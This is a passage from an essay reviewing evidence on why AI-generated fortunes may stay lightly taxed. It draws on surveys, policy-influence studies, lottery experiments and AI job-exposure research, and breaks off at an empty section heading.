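The Collective Intelligence Project, which consults the public about AI, ran a larger survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries with the Windfall Trust, a group concerned with sharing AI's economic gains. According to the project's report, *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 46% of participants chose the fact that AI is built on shared human knowledge when asked why its benefits should be shared. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for personal data that companies had used without consent.

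The shared-knowledge argument is that the companies did not create all of the wealth themselves, so someone can accept it without expecting to lose a job or get rich. It was the most common answer in every income group, although 59% of people who were financially comfortable expected AI's benefits to reach them, compared with 40% of those who were struggling. Lost jobs came first in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and in the Middle East and North Africa, where 50% chose that reason.

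But the question assumed that the benefits should be shared, so the answers do not show how many people think AI founders deserve their fortunes. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants online, 67% of them under 35, and does not present the results as representative of any country.

In other answers, people also seemed to care about need and the value of work. For a fund that shared AI wealth, 64% would start with the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused the poverty there. When offered two futures in which AI does most tasks, 52% chose guaranteed jobs and 39% chose a guaranteed income. People with insecure finances also preferred jobs, unless they disliked their current one.

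People can support sharing AI wealth without trusting their government to distribute it. In the survey, 57% said they would want free public services for their community if AI automated many local jobs, while 10% would want cash. But when asked about a global AI fund, 67% wanted it to send cash directly to people, and 9% favoured government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them. Among respondents, 56% distrusted their own government, and corruption was the most common worry about such a fund. The two questions described different situations, so distrust may explain only part of the difference.

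### Whether ideology follows interest

A defender of the aspirational view can accept most of this evidence and still argue that self-interest shapes beliefs about fairness. People who hope to get rich have a motive to believe that effort is rewarded, and people who are already rich have a motive to believe they earned their wealth. The hope of getting rich could then make people more tolerant of concentrated wealth indirectly, by shaping their ideology.

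Piketty replies that if people invented beliefs to excuse their interests, their votes would match their incomes perfectly, which they do not. This answers the crudest version of the objection well, but beliefs might follow interests only loosely, or they might follow hopes that have little to do with present income.

Some evidence supports the objection that people's sense of fairness suits their own position. In the experiment with pairs of workers, highly educated Americans accepted more inequality than other Americans, though education made no difference in Norway. In a similar experiment, Cohn, Jessen, Klašnja and their co-authors found that wealthy Americans redistributed less than the rest of the population. The difference came mainly from people who had made their money rather than been born into it. Success may have changed their idea of fairness, but people who already accepted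 inequality may also have been more likely to pursue wealth.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing people's hopes and then asking them to divide money between strangers. For example, they could give a random half of participants a better-informed forecast of their own future income. If people who became more hopeful also accepted larger gaps between the strangers, hope would be shaping their sense of fairness. Moore and colleagues address a related question by comparing how well ideology and expected income predict policy views.

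AI may also provide a natural test, because it could raise some people's prospects and damage others' within a few years. Researchers would need to record both groups' beliefs beforehand. If programmers who lost their prospects began to credit luck for success and then came to favour taxing the rich, that would suggest that self-interest shapes ideology. If they favoured higher taxes but still believed that effort decides who succeeds, self-interest would be affecting their votes directly. If neither their beliefs nor their votes changed, ideology would have outweighed a large change in personal prospects.

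## The view that the public objects but does not act

Great fortunes could stay lightly taxed even if most people object. The explanations so far assume that taxes on them stay low because many people want that, but Palomino and Sebastian found large majorities for a wealth tax in the United Kingdom and Spain.

On this view, politicians may follow other people's wishes, voters may distrust the government that would collect the tax, or voters may never press politicians to act on their objection. None of these explanations requires anyone to hope to become rich. If the view is right, majorities should often support taxing the rich without any change in policy.

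### Whose wishes become policy

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. They estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among affluent people at the 90th percentile, and recorded which side the major interest groups took. Bashir (2015) reprints their main result, in which a higher number means that policy follows a group's wishes more closely:

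| Whose wishes | Considered alone | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens' apparent influence on policy almost disappears after controlling for the preferences of affluent citizens and organized interest groups. They concluded that ordinary Americans get the policies they want mostly when richer Americans want them too. Journalists called this oligarchy, though Gilens and Page did not.

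Affluent and average citizens want nearly the same things (their levels of support have a correlation of 0.94), so it is hard to separate one group's influence from the other's. Bashir simulated a world in which average citizens had real influence, and the method still estimated that influence as near zero in more than a fifth of trials. But the simulation exaggerated the problem, because Bashir discarded about 95% of the artificial datasets, and those that remained made average citizens' influence look unusually weak. Without that filter, and without a step that shrank the influence Bashir had built in, the estimate was near zero in fewer than 1% of trials.

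Bashir's simpler objections hold up better. The model accounts for only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes, and it predicts almost the same number of policy changes if the figures for average and affluent citizens are swapped.

Another approach is to count who wins when the groups disagree. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) reports that majorities of the affluent and the middle were on the same side on 89.6% of the proposals. Of the other 185, the affluent won 98 and the middle 87. *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?* (2020) calls such win rates an unreliable measure of influence. One reason may be that in 67 of the middle's 87 wins, the affluent wanted a change that failed, as most proposed changes do. Proposals that only the affluent favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle favoured. Proposals that only the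 poor favoured passed 18.6% of the time, according to a CPS Blog summary of Wlezien's analysis.

The affluent also used their wins for more than tax cuts. Branham and colleagues found that the affluent got 15 conservative policies over the middle class's objections and 8 liberal ones, including access to an abortion pill.

### Why the data cannot settle it

In earlier work, Gilens dealt with the overlap by looking only at proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows how this can mislead. Four invented proposals illustrate the problem:

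| Proposal | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 40% |

B does better than A, and D does better than C, so among proposals that appeal more to the same group, support from the poor goes with a higher chance of passing. This relationship disappears when all four are combined, as the average chance is 40% whether 20%, 40% or 60% of the poor are in favour. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. When Enns allowed for it in Gilens's data, the estimated influence of the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and that of the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

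This doesn't prove that politicians listen to the poor, because two different rules produce exactly the chances in the table. Politicians might follow only the rich, so that the chance is 20% plus half the share of the rich in favour. Or they might follow only the poor, so that the chance is 10% plus half the share of the poor in favour, while something else, perhaps business lobbying or the politicians' own opinions, adds 20 points for any proposal that the rich like more than the poor do. Enns simulated a world in which only the affluent counted and another in which only the poor did, and the corrected method gave nearly the same estimates for both.

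Gilens and Page's 2014 result comes from a different calculation, which depends on how much of the agreement between affluent and average citizens they attribute to survey errors. Enns thinks they assumed too much error, and found that the result changes with the amount assumed. When Enns treated the public as one group, its wishes predicted policy at least as well as those of business groups. So the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence is unproven, and the public as a whole probably has some.

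In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much. It still seemed to him that "rich people rule", which he takes to be a claim about relative influence. Enns agreed that the affluent and the very rich differ in influence, but said that Gilens's data do not cover the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. The influence of such families is almost no evidence of how much influence an AI founder with $20 billion has.

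In 2015, Enns and Gilens debated why the middle class doesn't vote for politicians who would serve it better. Enns argued that it usually gets the policies it wants. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that this is not enough if people get their way only because richer people happen to agree. He found that affluent people were twice as likely as the middle class to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns wrote in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used only 5.1% of the proposals, and that closing the gap would have changed about 20 policy outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Even so few outcomes could matter a great deal if one of them decided who owns or controls advanced AI.

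### Why AI companies would want influence

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulators that they serve the industry rather than the public. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI gives technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. Training and running AI takes huge amounts of computing, so companies have invested more in fixed assets, and capital has become more concentrated.

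Fixed assets matter because their owners cannot easily leave if a government passes a law they dislike. A software company can move its staff abroad, but the owner of a data centre cannot easily move the building. This partly answers Trammell and Patel's worry that capital would flee taxation, though a company can still build its next data centre elsewhere. The owner also has more to lose from a hostile law, and so more reason to try to prevent one.

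Concentration makes political action worthwhile for the owners but not for anyone else. A tax of $10 billion a year that fell equally on five companies would cost each of them $2 billion. The revenue, shared among some 340 million Americans, would give each person about $29. Each company could afford many lobbyists to fight the tax, but few people would spend an evening defending $29 a year.

These are reasons to expect companies to seek influence, but they don't show that companies get it. Even a full account of AI companies' spending on lobbying and campaigns would show how much they value influence, not how many decisions they change. The public is also more likely to act when people could lose something worth more than $29, such as a job.

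### Distrust of the government

People who think the rich have too much may not want the government to take it. People who trust the national government more also tend to support welfare spending more. This suggests that distrust is an obstacle to redistribution, though the experimental evidence is less straightforward.

In a 2015 study by Kuziemko and colleagues, described in a research review by Grimalda and colleagues, Americans who learned how unequal incomes were trusted the government less. Many seemed to blame the government for letting the gap grow, and more than 89% of participants agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their largest campaign contributors. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers deliberately lowered trust by asking about lobbying or the Wall Street bailout, and support for redistribution also fell.

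Information about inequality changes few views on policy, perhaps partly because the same fact can both strengthen the case for taxing the rich and weaken people's confidence in the government that would spend the money. If these two effects are about equal, the average answer will hardly change, even though many people have reacted.

Raising trust in government does not seem to increase support for redistribution, which suggests that distrust is not the main obstacle. Grimalda and colleagues report that Peyton (2020) raised Americans' trust in government in three experiments, sometimes by a lot, without significantly changing their support for redistribution. Devine (2024) reached the same conclusion from four experiments in the United Kingdom and 19 years of Swiss survey data.

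Both findings can be true. Someone who wants to tax AI fortunes may give up on the idea after hearing that politicians are corrupt, but someone who thinks the founders earned their money has no reason to tax it just because the government is honest. Besides lowering trust, questions about lobbying and bailouts remind people of times when the government helped the rich. The evidence from raising trust is broader and more direct, so distrust alone probably isn't holding back a large majority for redistribution. A scandal over AI companies' influence could still reduce support for taxing them, even though it would make their power more obvious.

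The follow-up experiment did not reduce support for the minimum wage, perhaps because the money goes from employers to workers without passing through the government. Participants also became more supportive of private charity as a way to reduce inequality. People who distrust the government may therefore object less to sharing AI's gains if the money reaches them without going through it.

### Does AI move people to act?

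An objection has political force only if people act on it, and people object to several things about AI. In the survey behind *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought that AI replaces workers' skills, reduces jobs and wages, and benefits only firms. Another 33.5% thought that it complements workers' skills and helps firms and consumers in at least some ways. The rest doubted that it would have much effect or were very unsure. People in the first group wanted to tax and regulate AI, while those in the second preferred to help workers adapt. A politician who took up either cause would start with the support of about a third of the public.

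Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when politicians raise the issue of AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Among respondents who saw no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it.

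The other respondents read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one described both possibilities and promised to do both. Everyone could then choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition, or none. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement:

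| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The statements changed people's views in the expected directions, but none made them more willing to sign. The balanced statement made them less willing, even though it increased their demand for intervention. This drop came from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have good reason to avoid the subject, because raising it wins them few active supporters and nobody yet knows who will gain and lose from AI.

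That conclusion fits the optimistic and balanced statements better than the pessimistic one, which is the closest of the three to a campaign against AI companies. The pessimistic statement neither encouraged nor discouraged signing. All three statements, including the one that praised AI, slightly raised support for redistributive measures such as a universal income or a higher minimum wage, and by similar amounts.

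Overall, about 43% of respondents said they would sign the petition, but only about 3% did so on Change.org, and the researchers could not tell which statement the signers had read. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again around the turn of the year, the effects on policy views had vanished. Half of this group said they had become politically active on AI and automation or would in future, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

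AI has become far more prominent in politics since then. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control. Fortune's article on the poll, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), also reports that data centres had become a prominent subject in major midterm races. So politicians no longer avoid the subject, and people who have since formed firm opinions may react differently to the same messages.

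But voters who object may still not know whom to vote for. Few Americans in the poll thought that either major party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans say that AI is moving too fast. When voters in both parties are worried about an issue but trust neither party to handle it, they have little reason to change their vote.

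### When fear discourages people

Fear may keep people from acting against great fortunes, as hope does in the aspirational explanation. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of the countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics, including in discussions about technology policy.

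People who already distrust politics might expect the worst from AI, so the researchers also ran experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom. The British sample had 1,202 people (Labroots, 2026). Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labour, and others about one in which it creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement had significantly less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to engage politically with AI, according to the universities' press release (AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*). Part of that difference may be because reading about new jobs made people more engaged, rather than because reading about replacement made them less so.

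Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement did not have this discouraging effect. This may be because their invented politician predicted job losses and then promised to protect workers, so readers learned of a danger and of something the government could do about it. Granulo and his co-authors suggest telling people that democratic choices can still shape how AI affects work. If this is right, warnings about AI will produce more political action when they come with a specific proposal.

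Both studies asked people to think about jobs rather than who owns AI companies or controls their decisions. Losing a job is a personal threat, and someone facing it may be too busy looking for work to campaign. A few very rich founders don't directly threaten anyone's income, so they may be easier to ignore, but they also give people someone to be angry with.

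## Do people who expect to get richer oppose redistribution?

The aspirational view implies that people who expect to get richer would want less redistribution than others who earn the same today, while the fairness view implies that this expectation would matter little. This is the first point on which the five views clearly differ, and researchers can test it by asking people whether they expect to get richer and how much redistribution they want.

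A comparison has to control for current income, because people who expect to earn a lot usually earn a good deal already. It should also control for politics, because a conservative may be more hopeful about getting ahead and more hostile to taxes without either attitude causing the other.

### Surveys that find a link

Alesina and La Ferrara (2005), in *Preferences for redistribution in the land of opportunities*, found a link in the United States between expecting to get richer and opposing redistribution. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Its interviewers ask whether the government should reduce income differences between rich and poor, perhaps by raising taxes on wealthy families or assisting the poor.

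In 1987 the interviewers also asked whether people had a good chance of improving their family's standard of living. Those who thought so were about 10 percentage points less likely to support redistribution than others of similar income, age, race, education and work history. The sample included only 502 people, and the margin of error allows for a gap of anywhere from less than 1 point to about 20. The question also began with the words "The way things are in America", so agreeing may have expressed faith in the country as much as personal hope. Alesina and La Ferrara did not adjust for party or ideology, so much of the gap could exist because conservatives were more hopeful.

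Alesina and La Ferrara's main method was to estimate people's prospects from income records rather than from their hopes. They used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed the same American families since 1968. For families in each tenth of the income distribution in each state, they calculated the income a family could expect a year later and its chance of being in the top four tenths, which roughly meant earning more than the mean. They then assigned each survey respondent the figures for their own tenth and state.

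Among people with the same present income, those with the prospects of the highest tenth were less supportive of redistribution than those with the prospects of the lowest tenth. The gap was about 8 points when prospects were measured by the chance of an above-average income, and 12 to 15 points when they were measured by expected income. For comparison, recent unemployment raised support by 9 points. But hardly anyone's prospects differ from their neighbour's by that much. By the same estimates, a 10-point higher chance of an above-average income goes with only about 1 point less support.

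People's chance of reaching the top 40% of incomes predicted their views on redistribution, but their chance of reaching the top 60% did not, and neither did overall income mobility in their state. This fits the upward-mobility model well, because in that model mobility matters only if it takes a voter past the mean income.

However, this method gives everyone in the same income tenth and state the same expected income, so the figure mostly reflects what they earn now. When Alesina and La Ferrara controlled for current income in three other ways, the link between expected income and views on redistribution disappeared each time. The link between those views and the chance of an above-average income remained in two of the three.

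The wording of the question also mattered. People with higher expected incomes were slightly more favourable to spending on "welfare", but expected income made no difference when interviewers asked about assistance to the poor.

Calculated prospects can affect people's views only if people have some idea of what those prospects are. Rainer and Siedler (2007) doubted that people do, so in *Subjective Income and Employment Expectations and Preferences for Redistribution* they used people's own estimates instead. In a 2005 German survey, 2,848 employed men estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would get a pay rise above the general rate within two years, and the chance that their employer would demote them. The men also said whether a manager on the board of a large company pays too much tax, too little or the right amount.

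| Chance the man gave | Says managers pay too little tax, by chance of a pay rise | Says managers pay too little tax, by chance of a demotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 72% |
| 10–30% | 73% | 69% |
| 40–60% | 66% | 79% |
| 70% or more | 59% | 85% |

The link between expecting a pay rise and views on redistribution shrank by about half when Rainer and Siedler allowed for household income, education, willingness to take risks, beliefs about luck and other differences. Their estimates imply that a man with a 72% chance of saying managers pay too little tax would have about a 64% chance if he felt at least 70% sure of a pay rise, and about an 85% chance if he felt that sure of a demotion. Being less than 70% sure of a pay rise had little or no effect.

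These results modestly support the aspirational view. Only one man in ten was that hopeful, and most of them still thought managers paid too little tax. Rainer and Siedler did not adjust for party, and they left out the self-employed, who may be the most likely to hope to get rich.

In Germany, fear of becoming poorer had about twice the effect on support for redistribution as hope of becoming richer. *Who wants to redistribute?* (Ravallion and Lokshin, 2000) found that this fear also went with more support for redistribution in a 1996 Russian survey. Few Russians in the survey expected to live better and most expected to live worse, so it is better evidence about fear than about hope. If AI threatens many people's jobs while offering a few the chance of wealth, its effect on support for redistribution may therefore come mainly from the threat.

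### Asking Americans to forecast their own incomes

In a 2018 survey, more than half of Americans born between 1981 and 1996 said they expected to become millionaires. Moore, Choudhari and Wu (2025) cite that survey in *Does the prospect of upward mobility undermine support for redistribution?*, the most direct test so far of whether such expectations affect what people want from the government.

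In October 2022 they recruited 490 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each person estimated their present income and national rank, then forecast both for 1, 2, 10, 20 and 30 years ahead, in today's dollars. Three questions measured support for redistribution:

- how much redistribution they wanted, from 1 (none) to 10 (complete);
- which of seven bar charts showed their ideal distribution of income;
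- how much more tax a family earning $200,000 should pay than one earning $50,000.

On average, people expected to climb somewhat over the next ten years. But their predicted income in 30 years had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much redistribution they wanted. Economic conservatism had a correlation of −0.60 with how much they wanted, which corresponds to 36% of the variation in that amount.

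People who expected larger increases in income wanted slightly more redistribution, with a correlation of 0.15. The aspirational view predicts the opposite, but the correlation may only reflect that people with a lot of room to rise are poorer today. After adjusting for present income, politics and many other differences, Moore and colleagues estimated that people whose income forecast was one standard deviation higher supported redistribution only 0.03 standard deviations less.

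Of the 60 comparisons between a forecast and one of the three measures, only one passed a strict test for statistical significance. In that comparison, people who predicted a higher income in two years wanted a smaller difference between the two families' taxes, which is consistent with aspirational voting. But a single significant result among so many comparisons is weak evidence.

The contrast between 0.01 and −0.60 may overstate the influence of ideology. Opposing redistribution is part of what people mean by calling themselves economically conservative, so the −0.60 is partly a matter of definition. The correlations that Moore and colleagues chart also cover only the 134 people who checked their income against a tax return. In a group that small, the margin of error around a correlation of 0.01 runs from about −0.16 to 0.18. Half of those people were at least 51 and were forecasting their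 income at 81 or older, which is a poor measure of ambition.

The 490 respondents were also poorer and less conservative than Americans in general. Their answers to the three questions about redistribution had an average correlation of only 0.28. For example, 77% preferred a more equal distribution of income than the present one, but they were much less keen on having the government bring it about. Such inconsistent answers make any real link between expecting to get richer and opposing redistribution harder to detect. A strong link would still be hard to miss, because answers to the question about the amount of redistribution correlated strongly with conservatism.

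If ideology follows self-interest, adjusting for conservatism would hide part of the effect of the hope of getting richer. The unadjusted correlation of 0.01 is a better guide here, and it shows no sign of such an effect.

### Showing people that their forecasts were wrong

In July 2024 Moore and colleagues invited the same people back, and 262 of them gave usable answers. The researchers paired people with similar incomes and randomly chose one from each pair for the treatment. The treated group saw the income and rank they had predicted for 2023, then looked up their actual income for that year, learned their true rank and worked out how far off they had been. The others answered the questions about redistribution without any reminder of their forecasts.

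The treatment had no detectable effect on any of the three measures, however large the error it revealed. If overconfidence keeps people from supporting redistribution, those who learned that they had fallen short should have wanted more of it.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the correlations. A simple comparison of groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, which is several times the usual effect of giving people facts about inequality. The treatment also corrected only a forecast for the following year, and a person who earned less than expected in 2023 can still hope to be rich by 2040. Moore and colleagues did not ask for new forecasts afterwards, so they could not tell whether the treatment had made anyone less hopeful.

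Barton and Pan (2021), in *Movin' on Up?*, gave some Americans facts about how children's incomes compare with their parents' and gave others a 160-word argument for a particular policy. The facts didn't measurably change anyone's policy views, which agrees with the five-country mobility experiment. But the arguments raised support for cash assistance, housing vouchers and free pre-school classes, so the result can't be put down to people never changing their minds in a short online survey. News about mobility does not seem to have given people a reason to want these policies.

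### People who suddenly became richer

Because chance decides who wins a lottery, studies of winners give cleaner evidence on whether money changes political views.

These studies test self-interest rather than expectation. A winner already has the money and can see which taxes would take some of it. Someone who only hopes to be rich may not have thought about those taxes, and probably expects to earn the money, which could make a tax on it seem more unfair. If winning changed people's views, that would not prove that hoping to get rich does too. But if people's views of redistribution stay the same when they get rich, it is hard to see why self-interest would change the views of people who only hope to.

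For *Personal income and attitudes toward redistribution*, Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern US state between 1983 and 2000. Those who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes and marginally more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views on inequality barely differed from those of smaller winners. On three of four general questions, the answers leaned the opposite way from what the researchers had expected, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Econlib.

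*The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023), a larger Swedish study with more precise figures, analysed a 2016 survey of 3,362 lottery players whose prizes totalled $277 million. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, so it gave winners no reason to think about their prizes as they answered.

Opposition to taxes on capital rose by 0.044 standard deviations for each $100,000 won. Winners became more opposed to taxes on wealth, inheritances and real estate, which Sweden had abolished a decade earlier, but not to the tax on income from capital. The sums may explain the difference. Someone who won $100,000 could owe up to $803 a year if the wealth tax came back, compared with about $343 in extra tax on capital income.

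Support for redistribution in general did not change. The margin of error rules out a shift of more than about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction for each $100,000.

Winning had a stronger effect on opposition to capital taxes among recent winners. Brännlund and colleagues estimate that the effect would have been about 0.12 standard deviations in the year of the win. Ten years later, only about a fifth of a typical prize still appeared in official wealth records. Winners' opposition to these taxes seems to have faded as they spent the money, as we would expect if it came from self-interest.

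Winning may have nudged people to the right more generally. *Pocketbook Politics* (2024), a later version of the Swedish study, reports suggestive evidence that winners became more likely to support right-wing parties. It also cites two earlier lottery studies with similar findings, though one found the change only among people who had not previously registered with a party.

A housing lottery in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, gave winners the right to buy a government-built flat, which they could live in or rent out. Winners paid about $10,000 on average, nearly 40% less than the flat cost to build, according to J-PAL's *Housing Lottery to Increase Demand for Formal Government Housing*.

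*Does Wealth Reduce Support for Redistribution?* (Andersen, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) found that winning a home in a lottery hardly changed people's general attitudes to redistribution. But winners were less willing to tax homeowners and more likely to blame poverty on poor people's character. They also gave luck less credit for economic success, a finding repeated in the 2023 journal version.

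Swedish winners did not start to play down luck in this way. If anything, they came to believe slightly less in hard work. The two groups may differ because Ethiopian applicants had to save every month towards a deposit, so winners could credit their own thrift for the flat, which would be harder for a Swede who had scratched a ticket on television.

In all three countries, winners turned against taxes on what they now owned, while their views of redistribution in general changed little or not at all. Expecting to get richer could have a similarly narrow effect. Someone who expects to own a house or shares may oppose a tax on them and still want the government to help the poor.

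### How large an effect could remain

The surveys' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Rainer and Siedler wrote that their results considerably strengthen the case for the upward-mobility hypothesis, while Moore and colleagues see little reason to believe it. But the German result, converted into a correlation, is only about −0.06, because so few men felt sure of a pay rise. The American result from 1987 is −0.12 at most. Moore and colleagues' adjusted estimate is −0.03, with a margin of error from roughly −0.09 to 0.03, which includes the German figure and narrowly excludes the 1987 one.

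Differences between the questions may explain some of what remains. The General Social Survey mentions taxes on wealthy families and the German survey asked about a manager's taxes, but Moore and colleagues' main question was about redistribution "among citizens". People's own prospects may matter more when a question makes it clear who would pay, as they did for lottery winners.

It is harder to say whether country or decade matters. The two American surveys are 35 years apart and differ in their questions, samples and statistical controls, so they do not show that Americans' hopes have lost influence since 1987. Russia in 1996 was in an economic collapse with no close parallel in the other studies.

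A small correlation can still affect a vote if enough people hope to get richer. In Germany, about 10% of the men felt sure of a pay rise, and they were about 8 points less likely to say that managers pay too little tax. Even if hope caused all of that difference, it lowered the overall share who said so by less than 1 point. The 1987 survey allows for a larger effect. If two-thirds of voters expected a better life and this made each of them 10 points less likely to support redistribution, total support would be about 7 points lower, enough to decide a close vote. But that figure relies on an imprecise estimate from 502 people, and it holds only if the cause was hope rather than faith in America or conservative politics. An effect of 1 or 2 points fits the other studies better.

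## Do people who expect to gain from AI oppose sharing its gains?

Hopes about AI could affect support for redistribution more than general hopes of getting richer do, because AI may raise some people's pay and cut others' within a few years. If the aspirational view is right, people who expect to gain from AI should be less willing to share its gains than people who expect to lose.

The two studies that come closest to testing this seem to disagree. In Western Europe, workers in jobs more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution. In Britain, people who expect to win from AI support redistribution about as much as people who expect to lose. The European study identifies likely winners by occupation, while the British one relies on people's own stated expectations.

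### What an exposure score measures

In 2021 Felten, Raj and Seamans published a widely used score of AI exposure, meaning how far AI can do or assist with an occupation's tasks. It links applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to human abilities, and then weights those abilities by how much each occupation relies on them. An average occupation scores about zero. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, lists these jobs among the most and least exposed:

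| Most exposed | Score | Least exposed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education managers | 1.46 | Fitness and recreation instructors | −2.67 |
| Psychologists | 1.46 | House builders | −2.11 |
| Credit and loans officers | 1.44 | Gardeners and nursery growers | −1.97 |
| University teachers | 1.35 | Roofers | −1.75 |
| Lawyers | 1.33 | Vehicle cleaners | −1.71 |

Most of the jobs exposed to AI require a degree. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, compared several exposure scores and found that they consistently identify high-wage jobs as exposed. People in those jobs have a reason to oppose redistribution whatever they think of AI.

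Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) gives jobs a score that reflects how people use the company's Claude models, but a high score does not show whether a worker will gain or lose. Tasks that people hand over to Claude completely count in full, tasks in which it only assists count half, and the score weights each task by the time it takes. A job would score 50% if AI took over half of the working day and played no part in the rest. It would also score 50% if AI helped with every task and took over none, although that worker would have much less reason to worry.

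Gains and losses also depend on how much customers buy. Suppose AI lets each of 100 translators do twice as much work. If lower prices lead customers to order three times as much translation, there will be work for 150 translators. If orders rise by only half, there will be work for 75. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Some researchers therefore add a complementarity score, which estimates how likely AI is to raise the value of an occupation's work rather than do the work itself.

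AI's effect on workers can also change over time. *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Dias da Silva, Jimeno and colleagues, 2023) found that occupations more exposed to AI grew on average as a share of employment in 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019. But *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) found early evidence that AI may already be displacing British workers more than it helps them.

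People also don't necessarily know how exposed they are. In April 2026, Britons guessed that about 35% of the country's workers had jobs in which AI could perform or enhance tasks. The International Monetary Fund's estimate is closer to 70%, as Think Digital Partners' *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI driven job disruption* (2026) reports. Workers' expectations may therefore differ considerably from their jobs' exposure scores.

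### Workers in exposed jobs

Many people fear that AI will destroy jobs, but workers who are highly exposed to it tend to expect that it will make them more productive and so improve their pay and prospects. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this expectation should weaken their support for redistribution. Redistribution costs people more as their income rises, but it also insures them against losing their job. If AI raises workers' pay without making their jobs much riskier, redistribution costs them more, while the insurance is worth little more than before.

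Lall tested this with survey data and an experiment in Western Europe. People in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and of the left. They were also more supportive of the mainstream right, but less supportive of the populist right, which increasingly favours welfare spending. This pattern fits Lall's argument better than a general shift to the right would, since exposed workers seem to avoid pro-welfare parties on both sides. But well-paid professionals might vote this way even if AI did not exist.

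Knotz (2025), in *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, separated exposure to AI from complementarity with it, using many years of data from the biennial European Social Survey. More exposed workers supported redistribution less when AI was also likely to complement their work. People in jobs with high complementarity but little exposure supported redistribution more. Both results fit Lall's argument, because support was lower where workers had most to gain.

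However, Knotz also found that the link between exposure, complementarity and opposition to redistribution has weakened over the past two decades. Hardly anyone used AI at work twenty years ago, so a link that was stronger then can't come mainly from people expecting to profit from AI. It probably reflects something lasting about these jobs, such as their pay or the kind of people who choose them. This is a serious problem for any study that infers people's hopes about AI from their occupations, including the occupational part of Lall's.

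The results also depend on the exposure score. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* used three rounds of the same European survey, all from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and scored jobs by how much their tasks overlap with AI patents. It found that exposed workers were more likely to support the radical right, whereas Lall and Knotz found them less likely to support right-wing populists.

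Exposed workers don't lean right everywhere, either. In the United States, Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI than Republicans, which *The Politics of AI* attributes to where they work and what skills they have. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found that AI adoption helped the Democrats in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, as voters responded to improving local economies. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who gain from AI generally turn against the left, although voting for the Democrats isn't the same as supporting redistribution.

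### Winners and losers by their own account

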